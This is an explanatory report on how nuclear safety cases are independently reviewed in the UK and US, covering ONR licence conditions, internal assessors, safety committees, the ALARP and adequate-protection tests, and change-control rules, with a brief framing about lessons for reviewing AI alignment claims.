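# How nuclear safety cases are independently reviewed, and what that offers for reviewing AI alignment claims

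## Safety cases, licences and the people who review them

A nuclear safety case is the body of documents in which the operator of a nuclear plant argues, with evidence, that the plant is safe. An operator in the UK cannot lawfully run a reactor without one. Several groups who did not write the case then look for faults in it. Some work for the operator, and others work for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator since 2014. In the United States, the operator submits much the same material, called a safety analysis report, to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civil nuclear power. The NRC's staff review it, and so does the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts that dates from the 1950s.

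The UK system depends on the site licence. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor without one, and ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence it grants. Condition 23 requires the licence holder, or licensee, to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Condition 14 requires it to have proper arrangements for writing and assessing such cases, and condition 13 requires it to set up a nuclear safety committee. A licence alone does not permit construction. As ONR explains in *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a company can get its licence before it has written the safety report for construction, but it needs that report before pouring the first concrete that matters to nuclear safety.

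### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, ONR's June 2026 guidance for its inspectors, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. ONR expects a reader to be able to trace the case from claims through arguments to evidence. Claims are assertions that someone can check, and arguments are the reasoning that supports them, with its assumptions stated. Evidence is the facts that support the arguments, such as calculations, test results, operating records and data on how people perform.

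One example ONR gives of a claim is that the fuel "maintains its integrity as a barrier to fission product release", both in normal operation and in the faults a designer should expect. In most power reactors, the fuel is a stack of ceramic uranium pellets sealed in thin metal tubes called cladding. Fission products are the radioactive fragments left when atoms split, and nearly all of them stay inside as long as the pellets and tubes stay intact.

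ONR gives only the claim and a list of the kinds of evidence that might support it. For a water-cooled reactor, an engineer would fill in the rest roughly as follows. The main claim rests on a narrower one, that the cladding never gets hot enough to fail. The argument is that water carries the heat away as long as it touches the metal, and that it loses contact only when the heat flow is high enough to surround the tube with a film of steam. In each expected fault (a pump stops, a valve sticks open, a control rod slides out), the protection system shuts the reactor down before the heat flow reaches that level. The evidence would include laboratory measurements on electrically heated mock-ups of the fuel, which show where the steam film forms, a calculation for each fault, and a report showing that the computer code used for the calculations reproduces the measurements. If the argument relies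 on an operator pressing a button within ten minutes, the evidence should include data on whether operators do so.

A reviewer can challenge any step of this argument. For example, the experimenters may have run their tests at a lower pressure than the reactor's, or the code's predictions may have matched test results only for fuel bundles of a different shape. The list of faults is the hardest part to check. Even if every calculation in the case is correct, the claim can be false because nobody thought of a fault that breaks it, and rechecking the calculations will not reveal that fault.

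A safety case is usually a hierarchy of documents, with one overall report at the top, reports on particular buildings or activities below it, and a large body of analysis and records at the bottom. ONR prescribes no notation and tells inspectors not to insist on one, but it wants a case that people use. The analysis should yield the operating limits, maintenance schedule and training that keep the argument true, and those who run the plant should be able to find them. At the early design stage the case is mostly a statement of intent, but an operating plant needs the arguments and evidence worked out in full. ONR expects the licensee to re-examine the whole case at least every ten years. It looks for nine qualities in a case, including balance, which involves being open about the weak points.

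### Who answers for the plant

The licensee has prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. ONR lists this first among the fundamental principles in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft for consultation, and takes it from the principles of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body.

ONR's reason is mainly legal. The safety case belongs to the licensee because the legal duties fall on the licensee. There is also a practical reason, which is that the licensee hires the operators, sets the maintenance budget and staffs the control room day and night, while a regulator visits and reads a sample of the documents. If approval shifted responsibility onto whoever gave it, a licensee could treat permission as proof that the plant was safe and stop looking for problems.

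A licensee can hire contractors to write large parts of a safety case, but it must understand their work well enough to act on it. ONR now applies similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. A licensee that uses AI to draft or analyse part of a case should be open about where it did so and satisfy itself that the result is fit for its purpose.

American practice is similar. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support a commercial application with test data from reactors built under Department of Energy or Department of War programmes. The agency's announcement, which Newsroom America carried as *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), states that the applicant remains responsible for meeting every requirement and must identify any difference between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. The applicant may use another department's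 approval of a similar reactor as evidence, but the NRC still evaluates the commercial project itself.

### Two legal tests

British and American law define "safe enough" differently, so reviewers in the two countries read with different questions in mind.

In the UK the licensee must reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test, which comes from the 1949 coal-mining case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, compares how much a further safety measure would reduce risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, of putting it in place. The licensee may decline the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, ONR summarises this as two questions: what more could the licensee do, and why should it not do it? The test does not consider whether the licensee can afford the measure.

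Licensees sometimes compare the cost and benefit of a safety measure numerically. If *B* is the monetary value of the harm a measure would avert and *C* is its cost, the licensee should adopt the measure unless *C* is greater than *k* × *B*, where *k* is the factor above which the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. No statute or court has fixed *k*. ONR cites figures that John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. He suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk is low and around ten where it is higher.

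In an invented example, a new valve cuts the chance of an accident from 10 in a million to 1 in a million per year, the plant has 40 years to run, and the accident would do £10 billion of harm. Then *B* is 0.000009 × 40 × £10 billion, or £3.6 million, and with *k* at ten the licensee should fit the valve unless it costs more than £36 million. ONR accepts sums like this only in support of a qualitative argument, which seems right because the inputs are so uncertain, and a tenfold change in both accident probabilities would change the result tenfold.

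This calculation is usually unnecessary because relevant good practice settles the matter. ONR uses this term for controls that, in similar circumstances, normally bring risk down to ALARP. "Good" here means good enough to meet the law, which is a lower standard than the best anyone has achieved. Official codes of practice carry the most weight, followed by regulators' published guidance, then national, international and industry standards, then unwritten industry practice. The concept is regulatory policy and has no legal force, so a licensee may take another route if it can show that the risk is still ALARP. ONR acknowledges that the concept helps less with anything novel, because existing practice is then only a starting point and the licensee has to argue much more of the case from first principles.

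The American test sets a minimum standard. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a reactor licence depends on a finding that the plant will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". In practice, the NRC asks whether it has reasonable assurance of that protection. It has written detailed rules and presumes that a plant that complies with them is adequately safe. Congress never defined "adequate protection", and the NRC has never reduced it to a single number. The rules themselves can contain numerical limits. For example, the emergency cooling rule has for decades capped the temperature of the fuel cladding after a loss of coolant at 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). A US reviewer looking at the fuel claim can ask whether the calculated peak stays below that limit and whether the method of calculation is acceptable. A British reviewer would ask this too, and would also ask what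 else the designer could have done.

Cost also becomes a factor at different points in US and British law. A US federal appeals court ruled in 1987, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, that the Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it asks for more than that. British law takes cost into account from the start, but gives safety more weight.

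The British and American approaches overlap. The UK has fixed legal limits on radiation doses, and the NRC grants exemptions and uses estimates of risk. But an applicant in America knows better in advance what will satisfy the reviewer. The drawback is that somebody has to write the rules first, which requires already understanding the technology.

### The reviewers

The reviewers closest to a UK safety case are the licensee's own independent assessors, whose work is called independent nuclear safety assessment (INSA). In *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), ONR describes an independent person as someone with no line responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it and no part in developing the ideas under review. The licensee may still pay the assessor's salary. The nuclear safety committee is further removed from the case and takes a broader view. Under licence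 condition 13, reproduced in ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, the committee needs at least seven members, at least one of them independent of the licensee's operation. ONR is the next layer of review.

An American applicant also checks its own work. NRC quality rules require someone other than the original designer to verify a design, though that person may work for the same company. The application then goes to the NRC staff, the ACRS and the commissioners.

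| Reviewer | Who employs or appoints it | What it reads | Can it stop the work? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: independent assessors (INSA) | The licensee, as staff or contractors | New safety cases and changes to old ones, in proportion to the hazard | They can advise a halt; company rules can make their agreement a condition of major steps | Normally nothing; ONR can ask for the papers |
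| UK: nuclear safety committee | The licensee; ONR can object to a member | Safety cases, the most significant plant changes, key site arrangements | No, it only advises | Normally nothing; ONR gets a full record within 14 days |
| UK: ONR inspectors | ONR, a public body | A sample of the case, chosen by risk and novelty | Yes: ONR can refuse a licence or permission, or order a shutdown | Summaries and some assessments |
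| US: the applicant's design verifiers | The applicant | Design calculations and drawings | Only through the company's own procedures | Normally nothing; NRC inspectors can see the records |
| US: NRC staff | The federal government | The safety analysis report and supporting analyses | Yes, by withholding a favourable finding | The safety evaluation report, minus commercial and security details |
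| US: ACRS | The NRC commissioners, who appoint its members | The application and the staff's evaluation | No, it only advises | Its letters; most full meetings are open |
| US: NRC commissioners | The President, with the Senate's consent | The record built up by the staff and the ACRS | Yes | Their decisions and orders |

The two advisory bodies have no veto, and their influence depends on who sees their advice. A UK licensee that means to reject its committee's advice must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR does not want committees to approve or endorse anything, because that would undermine their purely advisory role. The ACRS reports directly to the commissioners, independently of the staff, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page. Anyone can read its advice, such as its July 2026 letter to the NRC's chairman, *Proposed Rulemaking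 on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), although the committee prepared partly in closed subcommittee sessions. Outsiders can therefore judge the quality of ACRS advice over many years, which they cannot do for a British licensee's assessors.

Both systems are changing. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to reduce the ACRS to its statutory minimum, and in November 2026 the agency announced a rule to focus the committee on novel and safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a much larger, 553-page rewrite of the licensing rules. In the UK, a government taskforce reported in November 2025, and ONR expects that the official response may significantly change the regime for new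 plants.

### Regulator-led and delegated review

The table includes both regulator-led review and delegated independent review. In regulator-led review, a public authority examines the safety argument and decides whether the activity may go ahead. The NRC staff's review of a new reactor is a clear example. In delegated independent review, assessors answerable to the company examine the argument, and the regulator checks that they are competent and free to object, and that managers respond to their objections. The licensee is responsible for safety from the start and remains so when the regulator delegates the checking.

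The UK uses both. ONR says that confidence in a licensee's internal challenge lets it target its own effort better, so the quality of the company's assessors affects how much the regulator reads. Those assessors may share the company's blind spots or its interest in a quick answer. An outside reviewer is less likely to share them, but usually knows the plant less well and sees less of the case.

Developers of advanced AI models now face a version of the same choice. An alignment claim is a developer's stated conclusion that a model will not pursue dangerous aims of its own. Like a safety case, it comes from the party that wants to go ahead, and it concerns a failure too dangerous to test by letting it happen. Nuclear reviewers have judged such arguments for decades and have left a record of what they caught, what they missed and what the reviews cost.

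## How a licensee's independent assessors review its safety case

Several people and groups work on a UK safety case before the regulator sees it. ONR's *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019) describes the typical order: the licensee settles on a strategy, engineers write the case, a checker verifies it, independent assessors review it, the nuclear safety committee considers it, and the plant puts it into effect. Licensees may arrange the steps differently, but every licensee must include a review by qualified people who took no part in producing the case. Some companies call this review INSA, and others call it independent peer review.

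As part of producing the case, a second engineer verifies the author's inputs, methods and arithmetic. The INSA assessor starts from the finished argument and asks whether it justifies what the company wants to do. For the claim that the fuel keeps its fission products in, a verifier would recheck the calculation of how hot the cladding gets after a pump stops. An assessor should also ask why the case assumes that only one pump stops, if two share an electrical supply.

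ONR wants the assessor to judge the earlier steps as well. If a serious error reaches INSA, the author and the verifier have both missed it, and they may have missed others like it. The licensee should find out how this happened as well as correct the error. ONR regards heavy reliance on INSA or the committee as a sign of problems in the earlier steps, and suggests that inspectors sample the assessors' reports to see how many problems they raise and how serious these are. The number is hard to interpret on its own, because a low one could mean that the authors did good work or that the assessors were reluctant to object.

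### One case, from draft to approval

Reactor 2 at Heysham 1, in Lancashire, had to shut down by 13 August 2021 for its periodic inspection and maintenance unless ONR agreed to a longer operating period. On 18 May, EDF Energy Nuclear Generation, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, asked for another 216 days, up to 17 March 2022, and attached a document justifying the delay. According to ONR, the proposal went through INSA and received an approval statement.

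Licensees normally keep their assessors' papers private, but the industry has published voluntary guidance on how such a review should run. *The UK Nuclear Industry Good Practice Guide To Independent Oversight* (2024) describes the steps. It comes from the Safety Directors Forum, a group of senior safety executives from the nuclear companies.

The manager who owns the case provides the documents and reference material. The head of the assessors makes sure that the assessors have the right knowledge and, if there are several, appoints one to lead. The lead assessor and the manager then agree on the scope, the timetable and the date of the meeting that will consider the report. The manager has some influence over when the assessors must finish, but should not choose them.

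Assessors review a proposal more thoroughly when a mistake could do more harm, so a minor change may need only one reader and a major one may need a team of specialists. The licensee grades each proposal by what might happen if it is badly thought out or badly carried out, and the grade also helps decide whether the proposal goes to the regulator. EDF put the Heysham proposal in category 2, which means that an error might increase the risk of a radiological hazard significantly but not seriously. Grading by consequence makes sense because the amount of physical work is a poor guide to danger. Postponing a shutdown involves no physical work, and changing one setting in a protection system may take only minutes but could stop the reactor from shutting down when it should.

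The assessors read the case and the analysis behind it. They also need the applicable standards, the company's rules for writing safety cases and the findings of earlier reviews. The Safety Directors Forum suggests a tour of the plant for assessors who need one. A case for postponing an inspection, for example, has to show that nothing on the inspection list will deteriorate dangerously in the meantime. An assessor might ask how the corrosion rate was estimated, whether the measurements came from this reactor or a similar one, and whether the argument would still hold if the true rate were double. The assessor should also check that the case covers everything on the inspection list.

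The forum suggests sorting the assessors' findings into three grades. An "issue" or "reservation" is a fault that the authors must resolve before the assessors can reach a satisfactory conclusion. A hypothetical example is using a corrosion rate for the wrong kind of steel. An "observation" does not threaten any mandatory requirement, but the authors should address it to support the overall argument, perhaps by citing a more recent inspection. A "comment" is a minor point, such as a typing error that could weaken the argument.

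The authors can respond by supplying more evidence, correcting the case or narrowing the claim, for example by asking for 100 extra days instead of 216. Other members of the assessors' team review the draft report, and the manager sees it before it is final. The manager can then correct factual errors but can also press for softer wording, so it helps that the forum expects colleagues to support an assessor who has to deliver an unwelcome message.

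The review ends with a written conclusion, which at Heysham was the approval statement. The forum uses the term "concurrence" for an independent assessor's finding that there is enough evidence to support a decision a manager is about to take. The manager should take the assessor's findings into account but remains responsible for the decision.

### Who counts as independent

ONR defines independence as freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to do the job without bias. In a case like Heysham, the first of its three tests, that the assessor has no line responsibility, would rule out the station manager. The second, that the assessor has no vested interest, would rule out anyone whose bonus depends on the reactor running through the winter. The third, that the assessor had no part in developing the ideas, would rule out a corrosion specialist who helped plan the argument in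 the spring.

That last test is probably the hardest to meet. Authors naturally consult the best specialist they can find early on, which disqualifies that specialist from reviewing the result. To deal with this, ONR distinguishes advisers, who help to get the decision right and may have a stake in it, from challengers, who ask for the decision to be explained or justified. ONR expects a clear division between the two groups and says that separate teams may be necessary.

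Assessors find it difficult to avoid giving any advice, because explaining why an argument fails also hints at how to repair it. The Safety Directors Forum accepts that assessors may advise but says that they must not become part of the process they are reviewing. If an assessor recently helped to make decisions on a topic, perhaps in a previous job, a colleague should review it instead. A sensible rule is that assessors may point out a gap but not supply the argument that fills it, since they would later be reviewing their own work.

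An employee can pass all of these tests. ONR allows assessors to have other duties, as long as an assessor who is challenging a decision reports to someone who is not responsible for delivering it. Assessors also have to know enough to question the reasoning, and an outsider with no ties to the company might be unable to tell a sound corrosion estimate from a poor one.

### When author and assessor disagree

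The assessor and the manager should resolve most disagreements through discussion. If they cannot agree, the assessor needs a way to take the dispute to someone who does not depend on the project. ONR expects the people who provide challenge to report directly to the company's most senior nuclear safety officer or director and, through that person, to have direct access to the board. The Safety Directors Forum goes a little further, saying that members of the oversight team should be able to report a significant concern directly to the chief executive or a nominated board member if the normal management chain cannot resolve it. It expects this to be highly unusual.

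ONR also suggests a more formal step, the letter of safety concern. The assessors set out their concern in writing, and management must respond formally. If management decides not to act, its response should record why. Unlike a refusal made in conversation, a written one gives the board, the regulator or a later inquiry something to examine. But ONR only asks licensees to consider having such letters, though its inspectors look for evidence that management answers them. ONR also wants the board to see the actions that result from independent challenge and to track them to completion.

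If the danger is immediate, the assessors can advise management to halt the activity, but they cannot order a halt. Company rules can still give them something close to a veto at hold points, which are stages that work may not pass until a named body has agreed. ONR looks for arrangements that require the oversight team's agreement before a plant returns to service or a new one starts commissioning.

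A company that writes its own rules could also weaken them. Licence condition 14 lets ONR prevent this by requiring a licensee to get ONR's approval for any part of its arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. Once ONR has approved a part, the licensee cannot change it without ONR's agreement.

ONR looks at the company's own independent view when it considers a particular reactor. Its report on an EDF reactor outage (ONR, 2025) gives "Independent nuclear safety" its own heading, alongside the inspections of the graphite core and the concrete pressure vessel.

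### The nuclear safety committee

The most significant cases also go to the licensee's nuclear safety committee, which considers whether the submission is adequate and how it fits with everything else on the site. The committee does not repeat INSA, and ONR says it should have no direct responsibility for independent assessment, checking or peer review. An effective committee also looks at staffing plans, outsourcing, suppliers and safety culture, which an assessor reading one case may not see.

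The committee has seven or more members. Licence condition 13 requires at least five of them to attend each meeting, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. A meeting of four insiders and one outsider is therefore lawful. Internal members can send deputies, but ONR does not want deputies to count towards the five.

The committee's test of independence is stricter than the one for INSA, which an assessor on the licensee's payroll can meet. A committee member is not independent if they benefit from the licensee in any way other than their committee fee. This excludes employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Someone whose firm works for the licensee may qualify only if effective barriers inside the firm separate them from that work. The licensee may appoint a retired member of staff, but not as the only independent member. It may also appoint people from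 a sister company if the committee's overall balance still gives real independence.

The committee can advise that a safety case is inadequate and recommend that the company reject it. The company does not have to agree, but paragraph 10 of the condition requires it to tell ONR, "as soon as practicable" and with reasons, if it plans to reject even part of the advice. This duty begins when the company decides it intends to reject the advice, so ONR may hear of the dispute before the work goes ahead. But paragraph 10 does not require the company to wait for a reply, so ONR has to use another of its powers if it wants to stop the work.

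ONR counts a point as advice only if ignoring it could significantly harm nuclear safety, immediately or later, or lead to a breach of the licence. The company can reject other points without telling ONR. This saves ONR from a stream of notices about minor matters, but the company could also reject a serious warning without telling ONR if the minutes record it as an ordinary point. ONR has some protection against this because it receives a full record of every meeting and expects the chair to make sure that the record includes differences of professional opinion.

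The committee can normally give advice only at a properly constituted meeting. A licensee may have a faster procedure for urgent safety proposals, but the committee must consider that procedure and ONR must approve it. ONR says the urgency has to come from safety, not commercial convenience. When using the procedure, the licensee should consult as many members as it can, including an independent one where possible, and bring the matter to a full meeting at the earliest opportunity.

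After the meeting, the chair should take the advice to the board or senior managers and find out what they decide to do with it. If they reject it, the minutes of their meeting should record why. These steps are similar to those for a letter of safety concern, but the duty to tell the regulator is a condition of the site licence.

### The wider oversight team

INSA reviews documents, but a plant's staff may not follow even an excellent safety case. Licensees therefore also employ people to check what happens in practice. The industry has no standard name for these teams. EDF has a function called Internal Nuclear Assurance, which ONR (2026) lists separately from INSA. Other companies use names such as "independent oversight" or "internal regulation". Some have one department do all the work, while others divide it.

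The Safety Directors Forum describes three kinds of work for assessors: reviewing documents, inspecting and observing sites and offices, and studying performance data. These methods complement each other, so to find out whether a company's safety meetings are useful, for example, assessors could read the rules for the meetings, check the minutes to see whether managers follow them, and then sit in on several meetings to see whether anyone questions the proposals.

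The team gets its authority from a written mandate, which the forum says the chief executive, the chair of the board or someone of similar rank should endorse. The mandate should generally let the team choose its own topics, go anywhere, speak to anyone and look at anything it needs to. If the company wants to put an area off limits, it has to say so formally, with approval at the same level as the mandate.

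The team normally has a detailed plan for the coming year and an outline for three to five years, with some time reserved for surprises. It should give most attention to the most hazardous activities, but also look for risks that managers think they have under control. At least every three months, its members should compare their findings with incident reports and the regulator's conclusions. If an incident investigation or an outside body finds a significant problem that the team missed, the forum calls this a "missed opportunity event" and expects the team to work out why it happened. A company that records these events honestly has a direct but partial measure of how good its reviewers are, since the record only includes misses that somebody later discovers.

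### Access, incentives and shared assumptions

The main strength of internal review is access. The assessors can walk around the plant, attend routine meetings, read the operating logs and talk to the people who wrote the case. They may know which pump has given trouble for years, or that operators find a procedure hard to follow. An outside regulator is less likely to learn these things. Internal assessors can also raise a problem before the company commits to a design or a date, when the problem is easier to fix.

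Assessors with that access work for the company whose safety case they review. The Safety Directors Forum wants them to be able to deliver bad news without fear of punishment, and recommends that their managers also be outside the operating side of the company. It advises larger companies to encourage assessors to take operational jobs, so that they do not become stale. This probably improves their knowledge of the plant, but it gives them a reason to be lenient with managers they hope to work for.

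Some of the forum's suggested performance measures could make matters worse. It proposes counting the findings that managers reject, and says the number should be close to zero if the assessors are competent and the company has a healthy attitude to oversight. It also proposes that managers fill in a feedback form after each assessment, and it treats poor marks as a sign of problems with the assessor's competence or behaviour. Both measures would catch a careless or rude assessor, but assessors can score well on them most easily by raising only findings that managers will accept. A company that uses these measures should at least check whether the rejected findings later turned out to be right.

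The company also decides how much challenge it wants. The forum says that an oversight team's success depends on the directors' appetite for challenge, and that there is no point in pushing a company towards excellence if it aims only to comply with the law. This may be realistic, but it means that internal review is likely to be weakest at the companies that need it most. ONR can counter this by inspecting the review arrangements and paying closer attention to a licensee whose internal challenge it does not trust.

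Commercial pressure affects authors and reviewers at the same time. When EDF wrote to ONR about Heysham, it had 87 days before the reactor had to stop. A serious objection during those weeks could have forced the company to shut down the reactor on the original date with little time to prepare. There is no public sign that this pressure influenced the INSA assessors, but ONR lists short resources, programme pressure, commercial drivers and incentive schemes as known "common cause failures" of the safety case process. It wants extra checks when deadlines are tight, and its inspectors may ask managers for examples of when they delayed a programme because of a problem with a safety case.

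Engineers use the term "common cause failure" for one event that disables several protections at once, such as a flood that stops both the main pump and the spare. ONR applies the term to reviews because it expects licensees to design the process for producing safety cases as they would a highly reliable engineered system. Suppose that three reviewers at the same company each catch nine out of ten serious errors. If their misses are unrelated, only one error in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 20 in every thousand errors rest on an assumption that everyone at the company shares, all three reviewers will miss at least those 20, even though each still catches nine in ten overall. A fourth reviewer who shares the assumption would miss them too.

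These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones, but the problem does occur. ONR cites the loss of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod, whose safety case had gone through independent assessment in an organisation that assumed the aircraft was safe. The best remedy is to bring in people with different assumptions, which is one reason for having outsiders on the nuclear safety committee. ONR also encourages licensees to invite other organisations to review their internal challenge, and the Safety Directors Forum arranges visits between companies for this purpose.

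Finding different people is difficult when there are few to choose from. The Peer Review Forum, an industry group that shares experience of reviewing safety cases, maintains *The UK Nuclear Industry Guide To Peer Review of Safety Cases*. According to the Nuclear Institute's *Peer Review Forum* page, the group is now working mainly on the difficulty of identifying, developing and keeping suitably qualified reviewers. The Safety Directors Forum advises companies to closely monitor their supply of certain specialists, including experts in human performance and in criticality (the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions). If only a few people understand a subject, the author's adviser and the independent assessor may have trained together or worked on the same earlier case. A company can hire a contractor instead, but the contractor may want more work from the company, and someone on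 the staff still has to know enough to judge the contractor's review.

There is little public evidence on how well these reviews work, partly because little of the assessors' work is public. ONR said in 2019 that its assessments often revealed problems with the clarity and accessibility of safety cases that the licensee should have identified. Those cases had already been through the licensee's own process. One cause ONR describes is that companies approve documents one at a time, so each can pass its checks without anyone testing whether the whole case fits together and people can use it. ONR gave no figures and named no companies, and an unclear document is a less serious failure than a missed hazard.

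More recently, in October 2025, *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 53084* (2025) reported that similar events were still recurring at the power station NNB GenCo is building in Somerset, and that a sample of the company's investigation reports had not identified the root causes. ONR gave the company an Amber rating, which means that ONR seeks improvement, and set out the actions it expected. The finding is about learning from events, not INSA, but ONR counts investigating the root causes of events among the jobs of a company's independent challenge function.

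## Which changes need the regulator's permission

Staff at nuclear plants constantly replace worn pumps, update software, rewrite procedures and correct old calculations. A regulator that examined every change would have little time for anything else. The UK and the US each have a rule for deciding which changes the regulator must clear in advance, and in both countries the company applies the rule itself. British companies consider how much harm a change could do if they got it wrong, while American companies consider how far it departs from the safety analysis behind their licence.

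### The UK: sorting by possible harm

Licence condition 22 covers modifications and experiments on existing plant that may affect safety. The licence defines a modification as any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. Software changes count, as do temporary measures such as deliberately disabling an interlock (a device that blocks an unsafe action). The licensee must classify each change by its safety significance and document why it is safe.

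ONR's *LC22*, an April 2026 guide for inspectors, describes four categories of change that a company's rules may use. Sites with lower hazards may set different boundaries between the categories.

| Category | What could happen if the company got the change wrong | Who normally clears it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | A substantial increase in radiological risk, for example a dose above 5 millisieverts off the site | The licensee, after INSA and the nuclear safety committee, and then usually ONR |
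| 2 or B | A significant but less serious increase, with most of the hazard on the site | The licensee, after INSA; it informs ONR under set procedures |
| 3 or C | A minor hazard inside a building | The licensee, after a simpler review |
| 4 or D | No effect on nuclear safety | The licensee, after a simpler review |

A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose. The UK Health Security Agency puts the average person's exposure at about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A change also belongs in category 1 if it would significantly alter the principles and arguments of the safety case.

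The licensee should classify a change by its unmitigated consequence, which is what would happen if the change went wrong and no safety system or operator intervened. The classification leaves out safety systems because it determines how carefully people review the change, and the review needs to establish whether the change could disable those systems. Some companies allow limited credit for a proven system that the change clearly does not affect. ONR tells inspectors to check that any such system would work without further action by anyone.

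Other licence conditions can require ONR's agreement to a change, whatever its category. EDF put its Heysham proposal in category 2, but the proposal still needed ONR's agreement under condition 30, which governs periodic shutdowns.

### Approval, consent, direction and agreement

ONR gives permission in several legal forms, usually through a formal letter called a licence instrument. *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (ONR, 2023) divides ONR's powers into primary powers, which come from the licence conditions, and derived powers, which the licensee's procedures grant to ONR.

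Approval works under condition 22 as it does under condition 14, but applies to the licensee's rules for classifying and controlling changes. Consent applies to a particular job: ONR can specify that the licensee must not start a modification, or move to its next stage, until ONR consents. ONR can also direct the licensee to halt a modification, which the licensee can then restart only with ONR's consent.

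Agreement is the form ONR uses most often under derived powers. The company's procedures say it will wait for ONR's agreement before starting certain work, and ONR assesses the safety justification before replying. A few licence conditions, including the one that applied at Heysham, also contain a primary power of agreement.

Breaching a licence condition is an offence that can lead to an unlimited fine or prison, according to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). Derived powers have no statutory basis, so if a company ignored ONR's use of one, ONR would have to consider using a primary power or taking other enforcement action. ONR still often prefers derived powers because they are more flexible.

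ONR can use these powers to make decisions it normally leaves to the company. It can specify a hold point for a change whose category does not require one. It can also step in during construction, before any radioactive material is on the site, so that a company can't build first and then argue that a safer design has become too expensive.

ONR can also delegate more. It can accept company rules that require fewer changes to be submitted to it, or release a minor hold point by email. If the company's rules allow it, ONR can respond to a safety case by telling the company that it plans no formal action, and the company can then proceed. None of this needs new legislation, so which changes need ONR's permission can differ between sites and change over time. But the details are in company procedures, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much a particular company decides alone.

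When a change goes to ONR, the regulator typically advises the company to allow three months. ONR expects to receive the submission only after the company's last internal committee has cleared it. If time is short, ONR sometimes accepts a mature draft early, but it gives no formal feedback on the draft, to avoid influencing the company's own review.

### The US: sorting by departure from the accepted analysis

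The American rule is 10 CFR 50.59 (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.59). Under it, the licensee compares each change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which the licensee keeps up to date. The NRC (1997) described the rule as a "regulatory threshold" and confirmed that the licensee determines whether a change crosses it.

The licensee first screens a proposal to see whether it counts as a change under the regulations. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the government's online code (the eCFR) as of July 2026, defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. A design function is a job that the safety analysis relies on something to do, such as a pump delivering enough water. Repainting the pump would not normally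 count as a change, but altering the signal that starts it would.

The licensee also checks whether the change would require changing the technical specifications, which are the operating limits and test requirements in its licence. If so, the licensee must apply to the NRC for a licence amendment.

For a change that remains, the licensee answers eight questions. Would it:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident in the safety analysis report?
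2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction?
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident in the report?
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction?
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report?
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report?
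7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against fission products, such as the fuel cladding?
8. depart from a calculation method that the report uses to establish the design or show that it is safe?

If any answer is yes, the company needs a licence amendment before it makes the change; otherwise, it can make the change without asking permission. Under the eighth question, a company may adjust an existing method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or switch to another method that the NRC has approved for that use.

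The word "minimal" dates from a 1999 rewrite of the rule (Federal Register 1999). Before then, licensees needed permission for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question", and on a strict reading any increase in risk did so, however small. The rewrite therefore let licensees make more changes without permission. The rule does not define "minimal", but NEI 96-07, an industry guide that the NRC has endorsed, gives some figures. For example, an increase in the calculated dose from an accident can count as minimal only if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the existing figure and the regulatory limit.

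The licensee must keep a written evaluation explaining why each change did not need an amendment. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of the changes and a summary of each evaluation. NRC inspectors also visit, traditionally every three years, to examine a sample of the evaluations. They check some of the changes that the licensee screened out as well, because nobody will have answered the eight questions for those. If the inspectors disagree with the licensee, the NRC can cite it for a violation, and the licensee may have to seek an amendment for equipment that it has already installed and may have been running for years.

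### One modification in both systems

Suppose a water-cooled reactor has two backup cooling pumps, each with its own electronic timer that starts it when the main pumps stop. The manufacturer no longer makes the timers, so the company that runs the reactor wants to replace both with digital ones that run identical software. The new timers are more accurate and reliable. But a single software fault could stop both pumps from starting, whereas the safety analysis assumes that only one would fail.

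A British licensee would start by assuming that the new timers fail and nothing else intervenes. The main pumps stop, neither backup pump starts, and the fuel overheats. If that could give somebody off the site a dose of more than 5 millisieverts, the change is category 1. The safety case would go through INSA and the nuclear safety committee, and then normally to ONR for agreement. The licensee might fit one timer first and run it for six months, with a hold point before fitting the other.

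The engineers might argue for category 2 because the plant also has a diesel-driven pump that could cool the fuel. An assessor should ask whether that pump starts automatically and whether anything in its controls uses the same software. If an operator has to start it by hand, the company has little basis under ONR's guidance for using the pump to justify category 2.

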